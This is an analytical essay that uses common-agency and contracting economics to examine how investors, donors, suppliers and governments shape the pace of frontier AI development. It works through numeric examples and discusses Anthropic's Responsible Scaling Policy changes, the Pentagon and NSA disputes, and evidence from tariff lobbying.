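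Suppliers differ from other investors because they sell more when developers race. Suppose an investor owns half of each developer and also sells them chips. If both race, its shares bring it 0 instead of 5, but it earns extra profit on the chips it sells to each. If that extra profit exceeds 2.5 per developer, the investor prefers that both race. Nvidia's stakes in several developers are therefore weak evidence that it would like them to slow down.

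Joint ownership wouldn't always delay release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares competing firms with firms that maximise joint profit. Competing firms may release AI too early because the first to release has an advantage, and this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But they may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiments. Common owners who wanted to learn about a technology might therefore want one developer to release it sooner.

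### One principal making offers to several developers

A principal can have trouble slowing several developers even if no other principal opposes it. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal 1999) studies one principal who makes public offers to many agents. In this setting, the principal makes too few deals if agents who refuse benefit from the others' deals, and too many if those deals hurt them.

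Both cases matter for AI. Suppose that the developers themselves earn the figures in the table of governments, and that they are currently racing. A donor who wants both developers to slow down has to pay each at least 3, or at least 6 in total, because a developer who refused would earn 8 while its rival slowed down. If the slowdown is worth only 5 to the donor, it makes no offer, even though the two developers would gain 10 between them by slowing down.

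A supplier who sells the means to race has a much easier task. Suppose both developers are going slowly and can race only if they buy extra chips. A developer that expects its rival to buy them will pay up to 4, because otherwise it would fall behind and lose 4. The supplier can therefore collect as much as 8 by selling both developers a race that costs them 10. If it charges slightly less than 3, each developer gains by buying, whether or not its rival does. The supplier is then certain to earn almost 6, although both developers would have been better off if neither had been sold any chips.

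If offers are secret, a developer that agrees to slow down for a payment of 3 can't check whether the donor has a similar deal with its rival. If there is no such deal, the developer may end up with 3 − 4 = −1. Segal shows that private contracts can fail when agents who accept are affected by one another's deals, because the principal can't commit to compensating each agent for the deals it makes with others. A donor would do better to publish its offers.

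Segal finds that a single principal can solve the problem with a contract whose terms depend on who signs. The donor could propose that both developers slow down if both sign, and that neither has to if either refuses. A developer that refused would face a racing rival and earn nothing instead of 8, so both would sign without payment and earn 5 each.

A principal who would gain 6 from a race could still break this pact by paying one developer slightly more than 5 to refuse to sign. The donor could prevent this by paying each developer 1 for signing. A conditional pact therefore makes defection more expensive, but whoever wants slower development may still have to pay every developer, while the other side pays only one.

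Such a pact also becomes more fragile as more parties sign it. Segal shows that if each agent has a small chance of failing to respond for an unrelated reason, and there are enough agents, no single answer decides the outcome, so each can refuse without expecting to trigger the punishment. Only a handful of companies are at the frontier, so this is less of a concern than the bribe.

### Exclusive deals and shared bottlenecks

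A backer may demand that a developer work with it alone. *Multi-Principal Competition for an Exclusive Agent* (Briceño-Arias, Hernández-Santibáñez and Moreno-Garrido, 2026) models two principals competing to hire an agent who can work for only one of them. In equilibrium, the agent does equally well from either offer, so the winner has to match what its rival would give.

Exclusivity, where the developer can accept only one principal's offer, can remove a compromise that both principals would have paid for. In the earlier example, racing was worth 8 to the investor, a pause was worth 7 to the donor, and a measured pace was worth 6 to each. Under exclusivity, the investor would offer 7 and ask the developer to race. The measured pace has the highest combined value, but the investor would have to pay for it alone.

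Exclusive contracts can also affect several developers at once. In one of Segal's applications, a dominant supplier signs up customers so that a competitor can't find enough buyers to enter the market. Suppose a new chip maker needs both developers as customers and would save each of them 4. If one developer expects the other to sign an exclusive contract with the existing supplier, it also expects the new chip maker to fail, so it loses nothing by signing too. Both may then sign, giving up a total of 8 in savings to protect a supplier's profit of, say, 6.

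If every developer depended on one supplier, the safety coalition would no longer have to win over each developer. It could pay the supplier 6 to limit sales to all of them, as it could have paid a merged developer. A government could impose the same limit with one rule for the supplier. At present, developers have some alternatives to Nvidia, such as AMD's chips and the ones Google makes with Broadcom, so a limit on one supplier's sales would leave them partly free to race.

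### How offers would change the race models

The 2026 race models don't include outside principals, but each has a place where their money would enter. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) assume that firms divide limited resources between speed, which raises the chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but delays arrival. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

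Investment and computing power would add to the resources in this model. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always speed up AGI, but that their effect on the risk of disaster reverses at the critical number of firms. UChicago Harris reports that when there are few firms, extra resources may improve safety because developers can afford to spend more on it. An unrestricted grant could therefore help if there were two developers and do harm if there were many. A donor who didn't know whether the number of firms was above or below the critical number would have good reason to restrict the grant to safety.

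In Gan's model, principals would mainly affect the size of the winner's prize, which is half of the industry's final value. The rest goes to the labs regardless of who wins. If the prize were a quarter of the total, the labs would put 8.4% of their computing power into capability research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. If it were three quarters, that share would reach its upper limit of 95%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 81%. Investors make the prize larger when they pay extra for the leading lab, while a government would make it smaller if it divided its contracts among several labs regardless of which was ahead.

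For the decision to release AGI, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* similarly proposes giving the loser a share of the winner's gains. If the share is large enough, players no longer deploy when they expect deployment to leave them worse off.

In Gan's model, paying for safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe less than reducing the prize does. If every lab had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the labs would raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% if the same safety work came with a common limit on speed. The extra computing power for safety and capability research comes from customer services, which the labs don't value in the model. Real developers need revenue from customers, so they would probably raise capability research by less.

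In the model of Fudenberg and Koh, offers would change how quickly profit grows with capability. Let α measure how much a firm gains from its own progress and β how much it loses from its rival's. Safety research advances at a speed g, where 1 is the fastest that a firm can go, and a constant risk of disaster λ applies whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety. Racing is an equilibrium if

λ ≤ (1 − g)α,

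and keeping pace with safety research is an equilibrium if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the upper cutoff is 1 and the lower cutoff is 0.5. At λ = 0.9, which lies between them, the firms might either race or keep to the safe pace. If investors' bonuses for progress raised α to 3, the lower cutoff would rise to 1 and the firms could no longer sustain the safe pace. If other principals' offers lowered α to 1.5, the upper cutoff would fall to 0.75 and permanent racing would no longer be an equilibrium.

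When both outcomes are possible, a small payment might move the firms to the better one. In a numerical example from Fudenberg and Koh, a leader facing a rival that always races would lose about 1.5% of its expected profits by keeping to the safe pace until the rival caught up. A donor could cover that loss, but the safety would be only temporary if the rival kept racing.

The models also disagree about how rivals respond when a single developer slows down. UChicago Harris reports that a credible commitment to go more slowly should lead competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with what the labs get anyway, but speed up if it is small. In the main calibration, a slight slowdown by one lab has no effect on the others. A donor who pays one developer to set an example therefore can't be sure that its rivals will follow.

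### Proposals to pace development together

Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

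Such a plan resembles the conditional pact, in which each developer slows down because the others do. The models differ on whether a voluntary pact would last. Gan concludes that it would not, because each lab could gain by speeding up while the others kept their word. But the labs in Gan's model choose a research share once and cannot react to a rival that breaks the pact.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other and can respond. If both promise to race forever once either breaks the agreement, they can sustain a safe pace whenever that pace is worth at least as much to them as both racing. Neither firm needs outside money, but offers from investors could still undermine the agreement by making a race more profitable. A pacing agreement among developers would therefore be safer if it also covered the rewards their backers offer for speed.

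The White House Accord of September 2026 covers neither speed nor those rewards. Gan predicts it will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from going faster. The accord's audits could reduce risk by improving safety work, but labs might use some of that improvement to speed up, as in the example with the larger safety share.

A binding limit on speed would raise questions about competition law. Gan distinguishes a common limit on research from an agreement on prices or output, and notes that American guidance calls for weighing the benefits of some joint ventures and standard-setting against their harms. Even the Accord's plan for regular meetings between companies may raise concerns. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. Investors with large stakes in several developers could slow them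 all through separate offers, without an agreement between the developers, but the effect on customers would be much the same.

Developers can also hide progress from one another. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms whose new models become visible to rivals only after a delay. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms can keep to a safe pace only if the delay is short enough. Principals could help by paying developers to disclose the capabilities of their internal models earlier. But if the firms think the risk is low enough that they would rather all race, earlier disclosure alone will not slow them down.

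## Promises that bind only in part, and deals that tie later principals

In a menu auction, the principals bid once and always pay what they offered. A real developer's backers bid repeatedly, and some pay before the developer acts, while others may refuse to pay afterwards. Böhm (2007), in *Political Insulation and Lobbying*, models lobbying as a menu auction but calls it a "strong assumption" that lobbies can commit to paying once the politician has acted.

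### What a principal keeps after paying

Suppose a donor would gain $5 billion if a developer chose a measured pace over a fast one, and an investor would gain $4 billion from the fast pace. The developer has no preference. If both pay only after the developer acts, the donor can get the measured pace for $4 billion. If the donor instead pays the $4 billion in advance, and the developer keeps it whatever pace it chooses, the investor can buy the fast pace for almost nothing.

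The donor could hold back the 4 and pay it later, only if the developer keeps to the measured pace. This works until the investor's gain from speed exceeds 4, perhaps because a rival has caught up. The developer must also trust the donor to pay. If the developer sees a one in four chance that the donor will dispute whether the testing was adequate, the delayed payment is worth only 3 to the developer, and the investor can outbid the donor.

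A veto gives the donor more protection. The donor would need at least 5 to consent, so an investor who gains only 4 from speed can't buy that consent. An investor who gains 8 could, but would have to compensate the donor for its loss. An official who isn't allowed to sell consent, such as a state attorney general, can refuse no matter how much the investor offers.

A vote is much weaker than a veto, because on a board of seven, one director's vote changes the outcome only if the other six split evenly.

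| What the donor keeps | If the investor gains 4 from speed | If the investor gains 8 from speed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fast | Fast |
| A tranche of 4 | Measured | Fast |
| A veto | Measured | Fast, if the investor pays the donor at least 5 |
| One vote of seven | Depends on the other directors | Depends on the other directors |

People who buy shares in a stock-market listing keep very little influence over the money they paid. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it listed on 19 November 2026. The buyers can't take that money back, but they can sell their shares, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money or pay staff in shares later. Anthropic's market value fell from about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day to nearer $1 trillion, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Such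 a fall puts pressure on a company only if it expects to issue more shares.

### A pledge the developer can withdraw

Developers also make promises. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026.

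In the model, a pledge matters only if breaking it would harm the developer, for example by losing it the trust of its staff. In the earlier example with four principals, the joint surplus was 20 for Fast and 18 for Measured. If the developer has pledged not to choose Fast and breaking the pledge would mean a loss of 3, the surplus from Fast falls to 17 and the developer chooses Measured. But if a rival's progress makes Fast worth 13 to the investor instead of 10, the surplus from Fast is 20 even after that loss, and the developer breaks its pledge.

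Competition was also central to Anthropic's explanation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

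Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. The capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Governments had acted slowly, and some of the safeguards for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards to be easy to meet, but said that this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

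The old policy had some success while it was easy to follow. Anthropic credits it with prompting better filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The company met the policy's requirements without undue burden. It acknowledged that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would pause alone while careless rivals went ahead, and it withdrew the pledge to pause before that situation arose.

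The new policy replaces it with conditional promises. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until it can too. Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is when principals are likely to offer the most for speed. The policy also requires regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals, but the goals are not firm commitments.

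On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning of its dangers, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The signatories include Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel prize for work on contracts, and people who want faster AI development. Constantin (2026) says in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center for AI Safety organised the statement and cited the dropped pause commitments as one of its complaints. "Quietly" is a poor description of that change, since Anthropic announced it and explained it at length. But Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought the company had broken its word, and some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth much.

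Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary flexibility. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reproduces an exchange in which Amodei lists costly steps the company has taken for safety, including supporting California's SB 53 and filtering biological requests aggressively. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better practices, and that development should slow but not stop. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports a finding that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier.

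Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would not have made the world safer, if one racing rival is enough to cause a disaster. But its reasons are a less convincing answer to the complaint that it broke its promises. Anthropic says it recognised in 2023 that it might be unable to meet the later requirements alone, but it still made the commitment. An employee or customer who chose Anthropic because of the pledge had no way to enforce it.

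### When the same principals bid again

Bergemann and Välimäki extend common agency to many periods, assuming that everyone has the same information. They study Markov perfect equilibria, in which the players' choices depend only on the current situation, such as how capable the developer's models are, and not on who kept past promises. If the offers are truthful, the agent's choices are still efficient for the parties, because each offer reflects what an action is worth to the principal in later periods as well as today.

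Suppose that Fast would damage customers' trust and reduce next year's joint surplus by 5. If everyone who would bear that loss is already bidding this year, Fast scores 20 − 5 = 15 and the developer chooses Measured, which scores 18. But if 4 of the 5 would fall on principals who only arrive next year, Fast scores 20 − 1 = 19 and the developer chooses it. The developer's choices are therefore efficient over time only if the people affected later are already making offers, or if someone present counts their losses.

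Repeated dealings can also make up for weak enforcement, although Bergemann and Välimäki's equilibria leave this out because past behaviour doesn't affect anyone's choices. Suppose a donor owes a developer 5 for work it has finished, and no court would enforce the debt. Refusing to pay would end a relationship worth 2 a year to the donor. If the donor values each year's gains at 80% of the previous year's, the future relationship is worth

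2 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 8,

so it pays. If it values them at only 60%, the relationship is worth 3 and it keeps the money.

The same reasoning suggests that an unenforceable safety pledge is weakest just before the release of AGI, when it matters most. A developer that expected AGI to make it independent of its backers would have little future cooperation with them to protect, so it might break the pledge then, even after keeping it through many ordinary releases.

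### Capacity that later principals inherit

In Böhm's model, a deal can benefit the current players at the expense of later ones. A politician can help an industry with a lump sum or a subsidy on each unit it produces. The subsidy is wasteful because it leads firms to produce too much. In a one-period game, the politician and the lobby never use the subsidy, because a lump sum leaves more for them to share.

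In the two-period version, a new politician takes over after the first period. By then, a subsidy would have drawn extra workers into the industry, and each worker forced out would lose some income. The new politician cares about that loss and is reluctant to cut the subsidy, so the lobby can keep it with a smaller contribution. The lobby shares the expected saving with the first politician, at the successor's expense. No workers are forced out in equilibrium, because both politicians choose the same subsidy.

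The lobby seeks a subsidy only if it would exceed what the successor would keep without any lobbying. When it does, the subsidy per unit is

[a / (2(1 + a))] × ϑ × m,

where a is the weight the politicians put on public welfare, ϑ is what a displaced worker loses, and m is the number of extra workers needed for one more unit of output. If a and m are both 1 and a displaced worker loses $20,000, the subsidy is $5,000. If a is 3, the subsidy rises to $7,500. Politicians who care more about the public waste more on the subsidy, because they are less willing to put people out of work.

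Each organised industry gets the same subsidy as it would if it were the only one lobbying, so the total waste grows with the number of lobbies.

A long commitment to buy computing power could have a similar effect. To apply Böhm's idea with invented figures, suppose that next year an investor would gain 8 from a fast pace, which requires chips costing the developer 5, and a new donor would gain 4 from a slow pace. If the developer hasn't yet bought the chips, the fast pace has a joint surplus of only 3, so the donor gets the slow pace by paying 3. If this year's managers have committed the company to paying for the chips, it owes the 5 at either pace. The donor would then have to pay 8, which is more than its gain of 4, so the developer chooses the fast pace and the investor pays it 4.

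| Next year | Investor | Developer | Donor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment, slow pace | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Chips already committed, fast pace | 4 | −1 | 0 | 3 |

The investor gains 4 from the commitment and could share that with this year's managers. Next year's managers and the donor together lose 5, although neither had a say in the deal. If a government wanted the slow pace and there were no donor, it would have to threaten a fine of more than 8 instead of more than 3.

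This motive depends on a change of management. If the same owners control the developer in both years, they and the investor together get 3 either way, so shutting out the donor gains them nothing. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of votes on general matters, which makes such a deliberate scheme less likely there. But a company may sign a long contract for an ordinary reason, such as a lower price, and that contract would still shut out the donor.

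Anthropic's commitments of about $900 billion, some of which run to 2045, could therefore make a later slowdown harder to buy or impose. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included $500 billion of its computing deals in a list of criticisms. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answered that such deals are ordinary business and predate the company's call for a slower pace. But a deal's effect on later choices depends more on how easily the company can get out of it than on its motive or date. If the developer in the example could sublet its idle chips for 4.5, the slow pace would be worth 8.5 in total and the donor could win again. A donor or government that expects to want a slowdown later could ask now for such deals to include rights to cancel or sublet.

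Safety donors can use the same mechanism. A grant for testers' salaries has no further effect once the money runs out. But if a donor pays for testing tools that lower the annual cost of a careful release by 3, the tools influence the developer as much as an annual offer of 3, even after the donor has left.

### Charters, trusts and statutes

How firmly a promise binds depends on who must agree before the developer can drop it. A company policy is the weakest of these devices. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic lists three more versions from 2 April to 26 May 2026. Frequent revision can improve a policy, but outsiders can't rely on any particular clause surviving.

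A company's charter is usually harder to change because shareholders have to vote on amendments. That requirement doesn't restrain founders who control most of the votes, unless another group must also consent.

A trust can provide that consent if it has a real veto. Anthropic's policy gives the Trust a veto in one narrow case: when the company justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that rivals' models already pose, both the board and the Trust must approve its risk report. But the board can change this rule without the Trust's approval, as long as it consults the Trust first. The Trust could respond by replacing directors, but might not prevail. Its veto would be firmer if it were written into the charter and could not be removed without the Trust's agreement.

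Conditions that an outside official can enforce, such as Delaware's terms for OpenAI's restructuring, are stronger than a promise the company can release itself from. A statute would also bind rivals, which would remove Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pledge. Anthropic concludes that outside bodies overseeing all frontier developers would probably be the best way to implement its safety recommendations for the industry. Amodei proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent fully self-improving AI, and says Anthropic hopes to formalise its voluntary steps over time.

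Statutes can still change, and legislators also face competing offers. Calvin complains that a draft bill from Anthropic would override significant parts of state law. A statute may also let the developer write its own promises. Anthropic meets its legal duties to publish a safety framework with a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Calvin says has no binding provisions on the models Anthropic uses internally. A law that set the limits itself would bind developers more firmly than one that only held them to what they chose to publish.

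## Does the model fit what has happened to real developers?

In the race models, a developer's goal is fixed, and its conduct changes only when its rivals or its technology change. In common agency models, a developer with the same goal may also act differently when a principal with enough at stake arrives or changes its terms. A principal who loses can still raise the developer's income, because the winners have to match its offer. A principal who can help or hurt the developer while giving up little itself will win more often than we would expect from its stake alone.

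Three episodes allow a rough check of these predictions. Outsiders saw only some of the offers in each, and none of the disputes was directly about how fast to build more capable models.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Investors pressed for his return. On 20 November Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, announced that it would hire Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to lead a new research team. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. The employees also stood to lose money if a planned share sale, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, collapsed. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that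 Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

Microsoft offered jobs to the staff, but it is not known to have offered anything to the board, which is the agent here. The job offer made the staff's threat to leave believable, so the directors had to choose between reinstating Altman and controlling an almost empty company. Microsoft had little to lose if the staff carried out the threat, because it would have gained a leading research team in return for the salaries, and the staff had little to lose because they had another employer waiting. This fits the prediction about principals who can apply pressure at little loss to themselves.

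The prediction about income gets no support. Nobody with money was urging the board to hold firm, so the others had no losing bid to match.

The reversal is weak evidence that investors push developers towards speed. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from concern about product safety or the pace of development. A board that cared only about its mission might also have given way, since the company couldn't pursue that mission without staff.

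### The Pentagon and Anthropic's limits on use

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was already Anthropic's customer when it began insisting that AI companies allow "any lawful use" of their models. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that choose and attack targets with no person involved. The department had threatened to remove Anthropic's models from its systems, to label the company a supply-chain risk, and to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to force it to drop these limits. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats were contradictory, because the department would be calling the company a danger while treating its model as essential.

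The contract gave Anthropic little financial reason to comply. Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, puts its value at about $200 million, or roughly 1% of annual revenue. The supply-chain label could have done far more damage. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted government contractors to stop using Anthropic's technology in any part of their business. Anthropic then had annual revenue of about $19 billion, some 80% of it from business customers. If the company saw a one in four chance that such a ban would take effect and cut its business revenue by a tenth, its expected loss would be about $380 million a year, nearly twice the value of the contract.

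A threat to take $380 million from a developer if it refuses influences its choice as much as an offer of $380 million to agree. But a developer that defies the threat may lose what it already has, while one that turns down the offer only goes without the money. A principal that doesn't get its way therefore raises the developer's income only if it was making offers.

Anthropic's other principals disagreed. Reuters reported that several large investors pressed for a settlement, but that some also thought Amodei would alienate employees and consumers who admired the company's position if he gave in. The six investors Mathews interviewed were divided. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*, found that the company's best-known backers stayed silent in public. Amazon's chief executive reportedly declined to take Anthropic's side when the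 subject came up with Hegseth. Amazon also does business with the government, so it had a reason to want the dispute settled whatever it thought of the limits.

After the dispute became public, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store, and Anthropic had a record day for new users. Its annual revenue rate had also risen from $14 billion in a few weeks. The Pentagon's losing bid does not explain all of this growth. Anthropic was already growing quickly, most of its revenue came from businesses, and the new users were not trying to outbid the Pentagon but were probably responding to publicity.

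OpenAI's conduct did change. It had held back from classified work because it thought its safeguards weren't ready, but it reached an agreement with the department on 27 February, the day after Amodei's refusal. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the contract allows "all lawful purposes" but keeps the models in the cloud, under safety systems OpenAI runs. The company says it shares both of Anthropic's limits and that the contract ties the relevant protections to the law as it stood at signing. On 2 March it added wording against domestic surveillance, including surveillance with personal data bought from companies.

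If OpenAI's account is right, the department accepted restrictions close to those it was punishing Anthropic for. It may have cared less about the uses themselves than about who would decide on them. It may also have wanted to discourage other contractors from arguing. In August, Judge Rita Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. A one-time menu auction leaves out this motive, because a principal in it gains nothing from discouraging later disputes.

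Anthropic kept its limits and sued. The department's letter confirming the designation arrived on 4 March, and Amodei (2026) argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only work done directly under the department's contracts. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, while Judge Lin's ruling in a separate case remained in force. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expects the full appeals court to grant Anthropic's October request for a rehearing.

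The department could threaten Anthropic with a large loss while risking little itself, particularly once OpenAI could take over the work, and Anthropic still refused. The model can explain this if Anthropic's founders, staff and customers together valued the limits at more than the expected loss. But it could explain any such refusal this way after the fact, so the explanation is weak without a separate measure of how much they valued the limits.

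### The NSA's reported request

In December 2026 the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency wanted any further work left to a small team that coordinated closely with it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports that the administration asked for a pause, after Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told officials of unexpectedly fast progress. One fear was that China might steal the work. It is unclear whether every company complied.

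In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. The companies announced no pause and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Three days later, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency disputed the accounts of its request.

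No report mentions a payment or a penalty. But VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. A developer that expects the same officials to review its next model has a reason to cooperate now, even if nobody states a condition. The NSA could offer easier treatment or threaten slower reviews while giving up almost nothing.

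The companies might have restricted the findings without any pressure. They depend on the same cryptography, and they brought forward their own switch to safer methods from several years away to the first half of 2027. No investor or customer seems to have been paying for more code-breaking research, so a pause would have met little opposition. A request to pause all capability research would cost the developers and their backers far more.

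The government also didn't act as a single principal. The NSA belongs to the Department of Defense, so Anthropic was sharing sensitive findings with one part of the department while suing another. On 2 December three federal bodies jointly found no immediate, widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice the same day.

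| | OpenAI's board, 2023 | Pentagon dispute, 2026 | NSA request, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principals | Microsoft, other investors, staff | Defense Department, investors, staff, customers | NSA and other federal bodies |
| Known offers or threats | Jobs at Microsoft; mass resignation | Contract; supply-chain label; forced compliance | A reported request, with no stated reward or penalty |
| Choice | Reinstated Altman | Anthropic kept its limits; OpenAI signed | Restricted the findings; announced no pause |
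| Not observed | What investors told directors privately; how many staff would have left | The terms Anthropic rejected; what Amazon asked of it | Whether research paused; what refusal would have meant |

### What the tariff data show

Studies of lobbying can test the theory on many more decisions. Goldberg and Maggi tested the *Protection for Sale* model of tariff lobbying on American trade barriers in 107 industries in 1983. Their results broadly matched the model's formula. After allowing for how strongly imports respond to price, protection rose with the ratio of domestic output to imports in organised industries and fell with it in unorganised ones. They estimated β, the weight on public welfare, at about 0.98.

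Gawande and Bandyopadhyay (2000), in *Is Protection for Sale?*, studied 242 more narrowly defined industries and allowed for firms that buy other industries' products as inputs. They also found the predicted pattern, but their estimates implied that the government valued a dollar of public welfare more than 3,000 times as highly as a dollar of contributions. The ratio implied by Goldberg and Maggi's estimate is about 49 (0.98/0.02).

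Both ratios seem inconsistent with what lobbies actually paid. A government with a ratio of 49 would need at least $49 in contributions to accept a policy that cost the public $1. Political action committees, the main legal channel for interest-group contributions, gave federal candidates a little over $100 million in the 1983–84 election cycle. Even if all of it had been for trade policy, it could have paid for only about $2 million of damage to public welfare at a ratio of 49, or about $30,000 at a ratio of 3,000. Economists put the cost of American trade barriers in the mid-1980s at billions of dollars a year.

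A lack of rival lobbies can't explain such small payments, because even a lobby without opponents has to compensate the government for the welfare it gives up. Lobbies may also offer votes, information or future jobs instead of money. The government may also have its own reasons for protecting an industry, such as saving jobs in a particular region, and anyone using the model would wrongly attribute that protection to lobbying.

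The estimates also depend on which lobbies a study includes. *Lobbying Competition over Trade Policy* (Gawande, Krishna and Olarreaga, 2012) used data from more than 40 countries and accounted for manufacturers who lobby for cheap inputs. This substantially changed the estimates of how much governments care about welfare. A researcher who overlooks opposing offers can conclude that a government is public-spirited when the lobbies are only offsetting each other. Likewise, a developer that appears to care about safety might only be responding to backers who want different things.

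*A quantile-based test of protection for sale model* (Imai, Katayama and Krishna, 2013) directly challenges the earlier results. It reuses Gawande and Bandyopadhyay's data without classifying industries as organised or unorganised. If the model is right, the most protected industries should mostly be organised, so their protection should follow the rising pattern. The paper finds no evidence that it does. Support for the model therefore seems to depend on how researchers classify industries, and classifying them is difficult because almost every industry makes some contributions.

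Tariff studies cover hundreds of industries with published trade figures, and economists still disagree about whether the common agency model fits the data. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, and much of what their backers offer is confidential, so inferring a developer's concern for the public from the payments it discloses would be unwise.

### Objections to treating a developer as an agent for hire

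A developer chooses many of its principals, while the theory takes them as given. Mathews notes that many of Anthropic's early investors had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and that one investor was impressed at a 2023 dinner by how frightened Amodei was of AI's risks. If a safety-minded company picks safety-minded investors, their later agreement doesn't show that the investors influenced the company. A company can also limit what its backers can do, as Anthropic did by giving its large business partners mostly non-voting shares.

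This objection is strongest for the early investors in a company that many people want to fund. It is weaker once the company needs tens of billions of dollars, which few investors can supply, and it doesn't apply to the company's own government. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders its views on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". The theory also predicts that a developer that cared only about money would seek out principals who disagreed, because their rivalry would raise its income. A developer that turns down generous investors who want something different is giving up money for its own goals.

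A second objection concerns those goals. Anthropic's founders can outvote its outside shareholders on general matters, and Amodei says the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of people its conduct affects.

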